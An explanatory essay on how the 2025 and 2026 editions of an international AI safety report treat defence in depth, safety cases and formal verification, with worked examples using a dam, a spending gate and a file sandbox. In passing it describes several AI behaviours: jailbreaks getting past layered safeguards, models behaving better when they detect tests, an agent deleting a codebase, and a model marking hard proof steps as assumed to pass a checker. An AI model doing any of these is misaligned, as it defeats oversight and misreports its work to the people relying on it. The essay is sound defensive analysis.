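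A safety case can also leave out the hazard that matters, a point for which the Interim Report cites the official inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. It suggests that a team of outside experts should write a "risk case" that argues the opposite side, and that the regulator should read the two together. This would probably catch some omissions, but only if the regulator has people who understand the technology well enough to judge between the two cases.

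### Defence in depth

The Interim Report argues for defence in depth because no single method offers even a partial guarantee. The practical strategy is to combine several imperfect safeguards, which the report also calls the Swiss cheese model. Every slice has holes, but something that gets through one slice will probably be stopped by the next. The 2025 Report compares this with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which prevents every infection.

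Some of the layers can be outside the AI system. For instance, making a biological weapon takes equipment and chemicals as well as instructions, and the 2025 Report suggests controls on those materials too.

How much protection do the layers give? Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards against people who want help making a poison. The developer has trained the model to refuse, a filter screens the requests, and another filter screens the answers. Each safeguard misses 10% of harmful attempts. Write A, B and C for the events that each of the three misses a given attempt. The chance that the attempt succeeds is

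P(all three miss) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

If the safeguards fail independently, each factor is 0.1 and the product is 0.001, or 0.1%. One attempt in a thousand gets through. But if the safeguards all fail on the same attempts, then any attempt that gets past the first also gets past the others. Both of the conditional probabilities are 1, and the total is 10%. The second and third safeguards have added nothing. (The total could also be below 0.1%, if the safeguards had different weaknesses that rarely coincided.)

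Both editions therefore recommend independent layers. Independence is hard to achieve when one company builds all the layers from similar data. The Interim Report describes research in which chatbots were more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that were rare in their training data. If the developer also trained the two filters mostly on English, a request in one of those languages could get past all three safeguards.

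Even a small overlap does a lot of damage. Suppose 1% of attempts take a form that defeats every safeguard, and that failures on the rest are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 9.1% of the other attempts. The share that gets past all three is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107,

or about 1.07%, eleven times the figure for independent safeguards. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 1.01%, whereas a fourth independent one would have cut 0.1% to 0.01%. A developer in this position should therefore look for a different kind of safeguard and not simply add another filter.

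To turn the calculation into a quantitative safety guarantee, the developer would have to justify an upper bound on each of the three factors. The third factor is the hardest to measure because it concerns only attempts that have already got past two safeguards. If the first two safeguards are independent, only about 100 of a tester's 10,000 attempts will reach the third. The test attempts also have to resemble those of real attackers, who will look for weaknesses that the safeguards share.

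The 2025 Report adds that defence in depth works mainly against accidents and deliberate misuse. It is not generally enough for problems from the widespread use of AI, such as large-scale job losses. A filter cannot catch these problems because each answer from the system may be harmless.

### How well the safeguards have held

The Second Key Update's figure, that attackers with ten attempts succeed about half the time, implies a success rate for each attempt. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

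1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5,

which gives a p of about 6.7%. A safeguard that stops 93% of attempts may sound strong, but at that rate an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, of course. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes the true risk higher, while some requests may be ones that a model never grants, which makes it lower.

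By the same arithmetic, adding an independent safeguard that missed 10% of attacks would reduce the chance of success per attempt to about 0.67%, and an attacker would need around 100 attempts to have an even chance. That is a real obstacle for somebody typing by hand, and the company might notice and close the account. It is less of an obstacle for somebody using a program to generate attacks, since the 2025 Report notes that such programs can try thousands of variations.

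The calculation also depends on all the layers staying in place. Some developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run the models on their own computer. The reports call these models "open-weight", and a user who runs one can leave out the filters. In the example of the three safeguards, only the model's training to refuse would then remain, and the share of attempts that succeed would rise from 0.1% to 10%, or higher if the user trained the model further to remove the refusals.

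A failure rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. The 2025 Report describes chat systems that refused harmful requests in conversation but behaved harmfully when researchers used them as agents. A company that measured its safeguards on a chatbot would need to measure them again before letting the same model browse the web or run programs.

The 2026 Report finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This finding is more serious because it affects the evidence for several safeguards at once. If a model refuses harmful requests more reliably when it detects a test, the developer will underestimate how often the training fails. Filters may also seem better than they are, since testers will see fewer of the harmful answers the filters are meant to catch. A safety case that relies on a model's lack of ability has the same weakness, because the model may be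 capable of more than it shows in a test. Neither adding layers of safeguards nor running more of the same tests corrects this kind of error.

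## Three ways to build in a guarantee in the 2025 Consensus

Developers test the safeguards in the Report to learn how well they work. The 2025 Consensus also covers research on systems that would meet their specification because of how they are built. The 2026 edition drops the short subsection on this research, 2.2.6 ("Guaranteed safety by design").

In the chapter on development, Tegmark and colleagues follow the usual order of safety engineering, which is to specify a system, design it, then verify it. Guarantees would normally belong to verification, but the chapter covers them in the part on design, in the last of its six subsections (2.2.6). The other five deal with training data, resistance to attacks, truthfulness, model editing and the avoidance of dangerous capabilities, and mostly aim to improve an ordinary trained network. In "guaranteed safety by design", the developer picks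 a design that somebody can prove things about. The lift controller was easy to check because its design tracked only 60 combinations.

The subsection describes three routes in a few sentences each: verifiable program synthesis, world models with formal guarantees, and compositional verification. It cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for the list as a whole.

### Turning a network into a program

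Verifiable program synthesis starts with a network that has learned to do something useful. Researchers work out which algorithm it has learned, write that algorithm as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets a specification. They can then run the code instead of the network.

Tegmark and colleagues illustrate the limits of this with a physicist who could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the procedure by which she recognises her mother, because she doesn't know how she does it. The steering algorithm works with a few quantities, such as position, speed and angle, and an engineer can state exactly what it should achieve. Even if somebody copied the recognition procedure out of the physicist's brain, nobody could prove it correct, because nobody can define in terms of pixels which photographs show her mother. The method needs both a program and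 a specification, and people have neither for many of the things that neural networks do well.

Tegmark and colleagues accept this drawback and call the method a form of "capability reduction", because the finished system can do only what someone has managed to turn into verified code. This connects the method to the preceding subsection, which suggests making AI safer by limiting its autonomy, generality or intelligence.

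The one study that they cite for this route is *Opening the AI black box* (2024), in which Michaud, Liao and colleagues extracted Python programs from small networks. Tegmark is a co-author. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent neural networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory in the form of a few numbers. If x is the current item, h the memory and y the output, then at step i

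h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where training determines the functions f and g. MIPS has four steps:

1. It looks for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, since a small network is easier to interpret.
2. It simplifies the network. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS converts them to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
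3. It records the memory over many examples and looks for a pattern. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded memories fell into four tight clusters, enough to represent two binary digits. One was the digit to output and the other was the carry. When the memory stands for whole numbers, the points are evenly spaced. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
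4. The network is now a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes it as Python.

Michaud and colleagues tried this on 62 tasks, each of which involves turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into a new list. They also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's latest model at the time, with three attempts at each.

| Solved by | Number of tasks | Examples |
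|---|---|---|
| Both | 19 | Running total; the number three places back |
| MIPS only | 13 | Binary addition; whether the count of ones so far is odd |
| GPT-4 Turbo only | 11 | Largest number so far; detecting palindromes |
| Neither | 19 | Addition in base 3; detecting perfect squares |

MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. The researchers wrote the tasks and discarded any that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the success rate of 32 out of 62 measures how often extraction works once a network has learned the task. They claimed only that MIPS could solve some tasks on which a language model failed, not that it was better than language models. Language models have since become much better at programming, so the comparison now matters less than the extraction itself.

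Extraction failed in two main ways. Some networks almost worked with whole numbers, but noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so MIPS could not find a formula for it. Others, including the networks that found the most common digit in a list, stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS can't convert into a table.

### Proving the adder correct

A task counted as solved if the program passed every test, which does not prove the program correct. Michaud and colleagues proved only one of the 32 programs correct, the one for binary addition. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and added statements of what should be true at each step.

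The program works from right to left, as children do on paper. At each position it takes the two digits s and t and the carry c, and produces an output digit y and a new carry c′:

y = 1 if an odd number of s, t and c are 1, and otherwise 0;
c′ = 1 if s + t + c > 1, and otherwise 0.

There are only eight combinations of s, t and c, and in every one of them

s + t + c = y + 2c′.

With three ones, for instance, 3 = 1 + 2 × 1. Now multiply the equation for the units by 1, the next by 2, the next by 4 and so on, and add them all up. Each carry appears once on each side and cancels, except for the last. If S and T are the two numbers, Y is the output and n is the number of digits, this leaves

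S + T = Y + 2^n × (final carry).

The output is therefore the correct sum, apart from a final carry that doesn't fit into n digits.

This argument works for numbers of any length. The Dafny proof covers ten-digit binary numbers. There are 2^20 (about a million) pairs of these, so a computer could also have checked every pair. For 100-digit numbers there would be 2^200 pairs, and only a proof could cover them all.

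If MIPS had produced the wrong program, Dafny would have rejected it, so nobody has to trust the extraction or the network. But the proof needs a definition of correct addition, and it doesn't cover the original network, which has to stay out of the finished system.

### Extracting programs from transformers

Later researchers have moved on to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer whose parts can only copy a value from elsewhere in a list or do arithmetic on a couple of numbers. The programs they extracted were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, most of them from the MIPS benchmark. They also handled five tasks that MIPS could not, involving continuous quantities such as the height of a falling object. Their program for binary addition scored 99%, so it cannot be proved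 correct, and they relied on tests rather than proofs for the other programs too.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used ordinary small transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, they prove that one can translate a GPT-2-type transformer exactly into a program if a step called layer normalisation behaves linearly. But the resulting code may be useless. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the translation ran to 16,201,616 lines.

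Huang and colleagues then cut this to three lines by removing whatever made little difference. They accepted a shortened program if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs, so the readable version was no longer an exact translation. On 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow strict rules), the models handled longer inputs than they had seen in training, and the method produced an acceptable program for nine of these languages. The researchers think whole language models are unlikely to reduce to simple programs, although parts of them might.

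In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied language models with up to three billion parameters. They had another language model write Python programs that imitate attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. The programs help people understand the heads, but an average does not limit what happens in the worst case.

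*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest to a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Somani first looked for the part of the model that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, but the best candidate got one of 512 new prompts wrong. Somani then replaced the attention mechanism with a short program and adjusted only the parameters attached to it. The resulting circuit provably picks the right mark on each of 1,280 listed prompts, but the proof does not cover the original model or any other prompt. Somani concludes, "We must build the object we can verify". *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes two other lines of research that prove facts about trained networks, such as a lower bound on accuracy, and notes that both work only on small models.

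A network's weights can also be written instead of learned. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks from a description of the task. They proved 12 of 15 such networks exact on every input in a stated range. One network checks card numbers. Its proof covers all 10^16 possible digit strings but took a tenth of a second, because the network can only be in 145 relevant states. Another network, which worked out days of the week, was a day out on every date until the researchers corrected a single constant. However, the language model needed a rule that somebody could already state, and the researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler when the rule is used on its own.

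This fits the contrast between the rocket and the mother. Researchers have proofs for addition, checksums and quotation marks, and they can define the right answer for each in one line.

### World models with formal guarantees

Program synthesis gives a guarantee about what the code computes. Engineers also need a world model to guarantee anything about the effects of the code's output. The world models that Tegmark and colleagues consider range from probabilistic causal models to "sound abstractions of physical laws".

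A probabilistic causal model records how likely each event is given its causes, so it can be used to predict the result of an action. For example, an AI system might control the gate of a dam. Heavy rain falls on 10% of days. On those days, the water overflows 20% of the time if the gate is shut and 2% of the time if it is open. On other days, it never overflows. In the past, human operators opened the gate on 90% of days with heavy rain and 10% of other days.

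In the operators' records, the dam overflowed on 1% of days with the gate open but on only 0.24% of days with it shut. A system that learned from these records alone might conclude that opening the gate causes floods. In fact the operators opened it because of the rain. A causal model keeps the two apart and calculates what would happen if the system opened the gate every day:

P(overflow if the gate is always open) = 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2%.

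With the gate always shut, the chance of an overflow on a given day is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the specification allows an overflow on at most 0.5% of days, a verifier can approve the rule "always open". If the climate changes and heavy rain falls on 30% of days, the true risk under that rule rises to 0.6% and the system breaks its specification.

A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model that never leaves out a possible behaviour. Suppose the dam overflows at 10 metres and the controller sets the gate once an hour. The water rises by at most 1 metre an hour when the gate is shut and falls by 0.5 to 1.5 metres an hour when it is open. The water level can take infinitely many values, but the engineer can divide them into three bands and have the controller open the gate only in the highest band.

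| Band now | Gate | Possible bands an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Low: below 6 m | Shut | Low or medium |
| Medium: from 6 m to just under 8 m | Shut | Medium or high |
| High: from 8 m to just under 10 m | Open | Medium or high |

The three rows cover all of the infinitely many levels below 10 metres, and no row leads to an overflow. A dam that starts below 10 metres therefore stays below it as long as the weather stays within the stated limits.

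Soundness is what allows her to transfer this result to the real dam. Write b(x) for the band that contains the level x, and G(B) for the bands that the table allows after band B. The table is sound if

b(y) is in G(b(x)) whenever level y can follow level x.

A storm that raised the water by 2.5 metres in an hour would break this condition, because it could take the level from 7.9 to 10.4 metres and the table has no entry for that change. Extra entries never make a table unsound, but they can make it useless, as too much caution did for the drug pump. If the engineer merged the medium and high bands, the verifier could no longer establish that the gate is open at 9.5 metres. It would therefore have to allow for an overflow and would reject a safe controller.

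A sound abstraction of physical laws would require deriving the limit of 1 metre an hour from physics instead of assuming it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this approach "very ambitious". Current theories are accurate enough for this in many settings, and the specification could require the system to stay within them, but the computation would be immense. The paper suggests building such models in layers, as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Even perfect physics would leave gaps, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws, and the flow of water into a reservoir depends on rainfall.

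People are even harder to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that the model list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the verifier check every case. This keeps the model readable and sound, but it can make safety much harder to prove. If an operator at the dam could shut the gate by hand at any time, a sound table would need an entry leading from the high band to an overflow, and the proof would fail. The engineer could restore it only by limiting what the operator can do, for instance with a lock on the manual control above 8 metres.

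Engineers have written world models by hand for the controllers of aircraft and self-driving cars. For more complicated environments, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that language models could write the world model as a program, which experts would then audit, and expects accuracy to be the main difficulty. Some recent work combines learned systems with explicit models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention a project by Gross (2026), in which language models wrote the weights of networks that choose actions. Gross then used a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the chances of different outcomes in a mathematical model, to verify how those networks behave in their environment.

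*AI and World Models* (2026) takes a stricter view than *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It argues that nobody can prove useful properties of a world model that is a neural network, so developers must build it from symbolic AI or ordinary software. It also argues that the model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. Meeting both demands is hard because the social world is where people have the fewest reliable rules to put into software.

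*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the objection that the world may be too complicated for any such model. It replies that an AI system able to carry out elaborate and dangerous plans reliably would itself need to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is only partly convincing, because a verifier needs limits on every relevant effect before the system acts, in a form that people can check, while a planner needs good predictions only for the plan it has chosen and can correct its course along the way.

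### Combining proofs about parts

Compositional verification means building a large system from smaller parts that engineers have already verified. Each part comes with a promise of the form "if this assumption holds, this guarantee holds", and the proofs fit together when each part's guarantee provides what the next part assumes. The dam might have three parts:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
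|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | The power supply stays between 11 and 13 volts | The reading is within 0.1 m of the true level |
| Controller | The reading is within 0.1 m of the true level | At each hourly check, it orders the gate open if the true level is 8 m or more |
| Gate motor | An order to open arrives, and the power supply stays between 11 and 13 volts | The gate opens within a minute |

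The controller can meet its guarantee by opening the gate at any reading of 7.9 metres or more. The gate will sometimes open slightly early, which does no harm. Together the three proofs show that, as long as the power supply stays in range, the gate opens within a minute of any hourly check at which the water is at 8 metres or above. The table of bands was based on the gate opening immediately, so the engineer has to allow for the delay. The water is at most 9 metres at the check and rises by less than 2 centimetres in a minute, so the dam is still safe.

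Checking each part separately saves a lot of work. If each of the three parts can be in 1,000 states, the whole system has up to a billion combinations, but the engineer checks only 3,000 states. When she replaces the sensor, she has to redo only the sensor's proof, provided the new sensor meets the same guarantee.

The chain must not be circular. Suppose the sensor is accurate only if the gate moves slowly, because sudden movement makes waves, and the controller moves the gate slowly only if the sensor is accurate. Both promises can be true even when both parts fail. Engineers can fix such an argument by showing that the system starts correctly and that each part's behaviour at any moment depends only on how the other behaved earlier.

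Tegmark and colleagues want "verification chains from the hardware level upward", linking the chip to its arithmetic, the arithmetic to the program, and the program to the system. The proofs by Bhattacharjee and colleagues depend on the lower links, because they assume that the chip rounds the result of every multiplication and addition according to the standard for 32-bit numbers. Many AI chips use fewer digits to save time, so the proofs don't apply to them. One of the networks, which measures distances in a maze, starts to give wrong answers at 684 steps in 16-bit arithmetic. Somani's proof has the same gap, because it covers exact fractions rather than the rounded numbers that a chip uses.

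Another network finds the shortest route through a graph, but it is exact only for distances up to 4,096. For anything longer, it outputs 4,096 without warning. A delivery planner that relied on that output would use a wrong distance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a simple guard that flags any output of 4,096, so that the next part of the system can rely on every unflagged answer.

The chain breaks at a part that has learned something nobody can specify. Suppose the dam has a camera, and a neural network checks its images for people in the channel below before the gate opens. The controller's guarantee depends on the network reporting anyone who is there. A proof about the chip and its arithmetic shows that the network's output is exactly what its weights determine, but that output can still be wrong. To prove more, the engineer would need a definition of which images contain a person,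 which is the same difficulty as in the example of the physicist and her mother.

She could use a measured error rate instead. The chance that at least one part fails is no greater than the sum of the chances for each part:

P(any part fails) ≤ P(sensor fails) + P(controller fails) + P(motor fails) + P(network fails).

If the first three are one in a million each and the network misses one person in 100, the bound is about 1%, and improving the other parts will hardly change it. The 1% comes from tests, so it holds only if the test images resemble those the camera will capture.

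An assumption about other parts can fail even when every part works as before. Elsewhere, the Consensus gives the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which don't behave quite like people. A compositional proof would at least state "the other drivers are human" as an assumption, so somebody could notice when it stopped being true.

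### Guarantees for some modules only

Subsection 2.2.6 ends with the remark that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system, which would "reduce the degrees of freedom that need to be actively human-controlled". This is the most practical idea in the subsection because it doesn't require a proof about a whole general-purpose model.

For example, the dam's owners could let a language model run the site. It would write to staff, plan repairs and request changes to the gate, but the verified controller would reject any request to keep the gate shut at 8 metres or above. Staff would no longer have to watch those requests and could spend their time monitoring the model's other work.

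The guarantee depends on the separation between the verified module and everything else. The language model could persuade an engineer to raise the threshold to 9.5 metres, or order a cheaper sensor that can read two metres too low. The dam could then overflow even though the model never touched the controller. The owners therefore have to protect the module's assumptions as well as the module. For example, they could require two people to approve any change to the threshold and have someone test each new sensor.

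The separation may not exist inside a neural network. Before making any replacements, Somani disabled the two attention heads that seemed to choose the quotation mark. The model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way of doing the task. A proof about those two heads would have established little about the model's behaviour, even on a task this small. Modules that engineers build separately, such as a sensor and a motor, are much better candidates for this kind of proof.

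The value of a partial guarantee also depends on how the system could cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a single system to combine very rigorous models of its machinery with weaker models of its interactions with people, and acknowledges that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously. This works well for the dam, because the worst accident has to involve the gate. It works less well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the harm comes from its words, and nobody can verify the part of the system that produces them.

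## Formal verification in the Consensus and the 2026 revision

Nobody can yet prove much about the text a chatbot produces, but every chatbot and agent also depends on ordinary software. Section 2.3.2 of the 2025 Consensus, "Quantitative and formal verification", lists three things whose properties engineers might prove: code written by an AI system, the scaffolding around a model (the programs that pass it text, store its notes and carry out its requests), and the measures that contain it.

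### Between attack tests and interpretability

Section 2.3.2 is the second of four sections on verification. The first covers robustness testing, in which researchers look for inputs that make a system fail. The third and fourth cover interpretability and "model organisms", which are simplified AI systems that researchers build with a known fault, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to see whether a safety method detects it. Tegmark and colleagues present all four as sources of evidence for a safety case, and note that evaluators often have too little access to a system to use them well.

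In one competition, participants found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial AI systems. This shows that failures are common, but not how many remain or how bad they could get. Casper and Mindermann, who report the competition in the 2026 edition, point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A safety case needs an upper bound, which quantitative verification is meant to supply.

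In the comparison with jet engines and nuclear reactors, safety standards for an engine apply to the whole machine, whereas scaffolding and containment are only parts of an AI system. An engine maker can prove things about the program that controls the fuel, but must measure metal fatigue to estimate how often a turbine blade will break. Engineers can treat an AI agent's scaffolding much like the fuel program, but they have nothing like fatigue data for the model. Tegmark and colleagues acknowledge that, with current models and methods, these techniques cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable ones.

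### How a proof about code works

Suppose a company lets an AI agent order office supplies, with a limit of £1,000 a month. A small program, the gate, decides which orders go through. Write L for the limit, s for the amount spent so far, r for the price of the next order and s′ for the total afterwards. The specification is:

- Before the gate runs, 0 ≤ s ≤ L and r ≥ 0.
- After it runs, s′ ≤ L. If s + r is within the limit, s′ = s + r, and otherwise s′ = s.

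The program itself takes one line: if s + r ≤ L, pay and add r to the total, and if not, refuse.

A program verifier, such as the one built into Dafny, turns each path through the code into a mathematical claim. If the gate pays, the claim is that s′ ≤ L whenever s + r ≤ L, which follows immediately from s′ = s + r. If the gate refuses, s′ = s, which was already within the limit. The verifier passes these claims to a solver, which searches for numbers that satisfy the conditions but break the conclusion. If the solver proves that no such numbers exist, the claim holds for every possible order.

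A month contains many orders, and the verifier can't check every possible month, so it relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first order and stays true after each one. Here the invariant is s ≤ L. It is true at the start of the month, when s = 0, and the gate preserves it, so it holds after any number of orders. For longer programs, finding the right invariant is often the hardest part of verification, and a correct program can fail to verify because an invariant is missing.

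So far the numbers have had no upper limit. Real programs often store a whole number in 32 bits, which allows a maximum of 2,147,483,647, and in some languages a larger result wraps round to a negative number. If the agent has spent £900 and orders something for £2,147,483,000, the sum becomes −2,147,483,396. That is less than 1,000, so the gate approves the payment. Tests with realistic prices would not reveal the error. A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic would reject the program, and the engineer could repair it by checking r ≤ L − s instead, which never produces a number too large to store.

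The verifier does not catch mistakes in the specification, which are failures of validation. If the engineer writes that each order must be at most £1,000 but forgets to limit the total, the verifier will approve a gate that lets the agent place ten orders of £900.

The gate is far simpler than the agent it restricts. It can be, because it gives the same response, refusal, to an enormous variety of bad orders. This is consistent with Ashby's Law, a principle from cybernetics that the 2025 edition cites, which applies when different disturbances need different responses. Tegmark and colleagues explain the law as meaning that nobody can usually guarantee safety with a controller simpler than the thing it controls. To guarantee that the agent orders the right supplies, the controller would need nearly as much information about the office as the agent has. The 2026 chapter on control no longer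 mentions the law.

### Proofs about scaffolding and containment

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. Casper and Mindermann use the incident to illustrate the need for sandboxing, which means limiting the ways an agent can affect the world directly. A simple sandbox might let the agent change files only inside a folder called "/work". The obvious way to enforce this is to check that each file's address begins with "/work/".

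That check fails for the address "/work/../records/pay", which begins correctly, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the agent reaches the pay records. Trying to prove the rule would uncover this, if the specification is about which file changes and not about the text of its address. The engineer therefore needs a mathematical description of how the file system interprets addresses. This is a world model, but it is much easier to write than a model of patients or voters, because people designed the file system and documented its rules.

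The companion report on agents in the 2026 edition describes an argument from Anthropic's work on sandboxing that an agent's environment has to restrict network connections as well as files, because a compromised agent can use whichever is left open to get around the restriction on the other. An engineer would need a proof that each restriction holds, and a further argument that the agent has no other way out.

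Even then, the agent could write a harmful program inside "/work" that an employee later copies to another machine and runs. The proof would still be valid, because no file outside the folder changed while the agent was working. Such proofs are good at ruling out accidents like the deleted codebase, where the action itself is the harm, but are much weaker where the harm depends on what people do with the agent's output.

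### AI systems that write code with proofs

Few programmers write proofs, because the work is slow and specialised. AI systems could greatly reduce the time and expertise it requires. Their mistakes would do little harm, because a proof checker would reject a faulty proof, just as Dafny would have rejected an incorrect program for binary addition.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) measured how well off-the-shelf language models could write formally verified code from a formal specification. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where the model works from a description in ordinary language and may produce bugs. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages.

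| Language | Number of specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

For the spending gate, the model would receive the two conditions and have to write the program and whatever the checker needs to accept it. Dafny's solver fills in most of the reasoning, so the model mainly supplies invariants and hints. In Lean, the model usually has to spell out much more of the argument. This probably accounts for part of the difference in scores, but the three sets contain different problems, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the language.

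About half of the specifications, 6,174, were new, which reduces the chance that a model had memorised an answer. The researchers also added a plain-language description to each specification and found that it made no significant difference, so the formal version evidently contained the information the models needed. But this also means the benchmark starts after somebody has done the difficult work of deciding what the program should do.

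Other benchmarks cover different parts of the job. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, compares several of them:

| Benchmark | Language | What the AI system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | Fill in the missing annotations, such as invariants |
| DafnyGym | Dafny | Supply assertions that help the verifier at one point in a program |
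| CLEVER | Lean | Write verified code |
| VERINA | Lean | Write the code, the specification and the proof |
| Dalek Bench | Lean | Complete or repair proofs inside an existing software project |

Filling in annotations is the easiest of these to define, and models have improved at it quickly. Bursuc and colleagues report that success at pure Dafny verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. All their figures date from September 2025. Given that pace, and how much more capable models have become since, the 27% for Lean is a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

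VERINA's task shows a risk that none of the success rates measures. If one model writes the specification, the code and the proof, it can make the same mistake in all three. A model that mistook the monthly limit for a limit on each order would write that mistake into the specification, then write a program that matches it and prove the program correct. A person still has to read the specification, which is usually shorter than the code.

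A model can also pass a badly designed test without proving anything. Dafny and Lean let users mark a step as assumed, which is useful for unfinished work, but a model could mark the difficult step that way to get its program accepted. Evaluators therefore have to reject any submission that contains an assumption they did not supply. They also have to check that the model hasn't weakened the specification.

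Suppose the scaffolding for an agent has 20 functions, each with its own specification, and a model has an independent 82% chance of proving each one. The chance of proving all 20 is 0.82^20, or about 2%, and on average three or four remain unproved. In ordinary AI-written code, an error rate of 18% would be alarming, because nobody would know which functions were wrong. Here the checker rejects false proofs and identifies the unproved functions, so an engineer can spend more time on those or have the model try again.

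Functions in real software also depend on one another, which makes proofs harder than for isolated exercises. Dalek Bench reflects this better than a collection of separate specifications does, because the model has to work with definitions and earlier results from the rest of the project. Neither kind of benchmark tests proofs about containing an AI agent. Still, the results support the idea that AI systems can supply many of the proofs that section 2.3.2 calls for, once engineers have written the specifications for the scaffolding and the sandbox.

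### What changed in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition renames section 2.3.2 "Quantitative verification of safety properties". It drops the separate section on guaranteed safety by design, formerly 2.2.6, and uses that number for "Building safer AI agents".

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions" | No equivalent sentence |
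| What the bounds apply to | "risk" | The likelihood of "certain behaviors" |
| What proofs show about code, scaffolding and containment | They "meet precise specifications" | They "have specific safety-related properties" |
| Aim of further research | "sound and practically useful techniques" | "practical techniques" |
| Verdict on frontier systems | Strong assurance is not possible with current models and methods | The same, plus a line that the methods are not "common or practical" |
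| Program synthesis, world models and compositional verification | A subsection of just over 200 words | One sentence of about 40 words |

Most of the new phrases describe weaker guarantees. Both editions use "risk" to cover the severity of a harm as well as its likelihood, so a bound on how often a behaviour occurs is weaker than a bound on risk. A system can also have a safety-related property without meeting its whole specification. For example, the spending gate never allows spending above its limit, but nobody has shown that the agent behind it is a good purchasing assistant.

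The 2026 sentence on the three design routes is vaguer than the 2025 passage it replaces. In 2025, program synthesis meant turning parts of what a network has learned into "formally verified code", but in 2026 the result is only "code". The revision also omits the range of world models, from causal models to abstractions of physical laws, and the chain of proofs that starts from the hardware. It no longer suggests that guarantees could apply to only some modules of a system, which is a loss because proofs about a gate or a sandbox are guarantees of this kind.

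The 2026 revision keeps the comparison with jet engines and nuclear reactors and the three targets of AI-written code, scaffolding and containment. The glossary still includes "guarantees" in its definition of verification. The introduction to the development chapter still describes methods for building systems that are "guaranteed to meet their specifications", with verifiable program synthesis and world models as examples. It lists them under design, where they no longer appear. This passage looks like a leftover from the earlier text, so it is weak evidence that the contributors still prefer the stronger wording.

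### Where the 2026 edition leaves formal methods out

The executive summary of the 2026 edition doesn't mention formal methods. Its research priorities are preventing misuse, making open-weight models safer, and finding ways to test and control systems that resist oversight. It does call for methods to "verify oversight" when developers delegate that oversight to AI systems, but it doesn't suggest proofs.

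The note that sorts research priorities by policy area covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, child safety and AI agents in the economy. Each recommendation cites a numbered section of the main report, and none cites section 2.3.2. This omission may not be significant, because the note also leaves out the sections on truthfulness, on interactions between agents, and on understanding how models work internally. The note recommends sandboxing for agents. It also recommends hardware that lets companies or states "prove they are honoring commitments", which is verification in the arms-control sense.

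One of the ten principles for managing risk in the companion report on agents is *validated deployment*, under which a developer should release an agent only after evaluations suited to its abilities, its freedom to act and the setting. The methods are all tests, and include realistic simulated environments, scoring by other models and gradual release. Formal verification does not appear. The vocabulary also differs from the main report's. The companion report says that a system's capabilities "are validated against its specifications" at this stage, whereas the glossary uses "verification" for checking a system against its specification.

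*Runtime assurance* comes closer. It requires that an agent's memory and actions "continue to satisfy the properties that were validated", even as its surroundings change. Casper and Mindermann describe AgentArmor, a ByteDance system that records an agent's actions as a graph and analyses the graph as if it were a computer program, so that it can apply security rules. This analysis might reveal that text from an untrusted web page had determined where the agent was about to send a file. However, the formal analysis covers only one run and does not prove anything about the agent's other possible runs.

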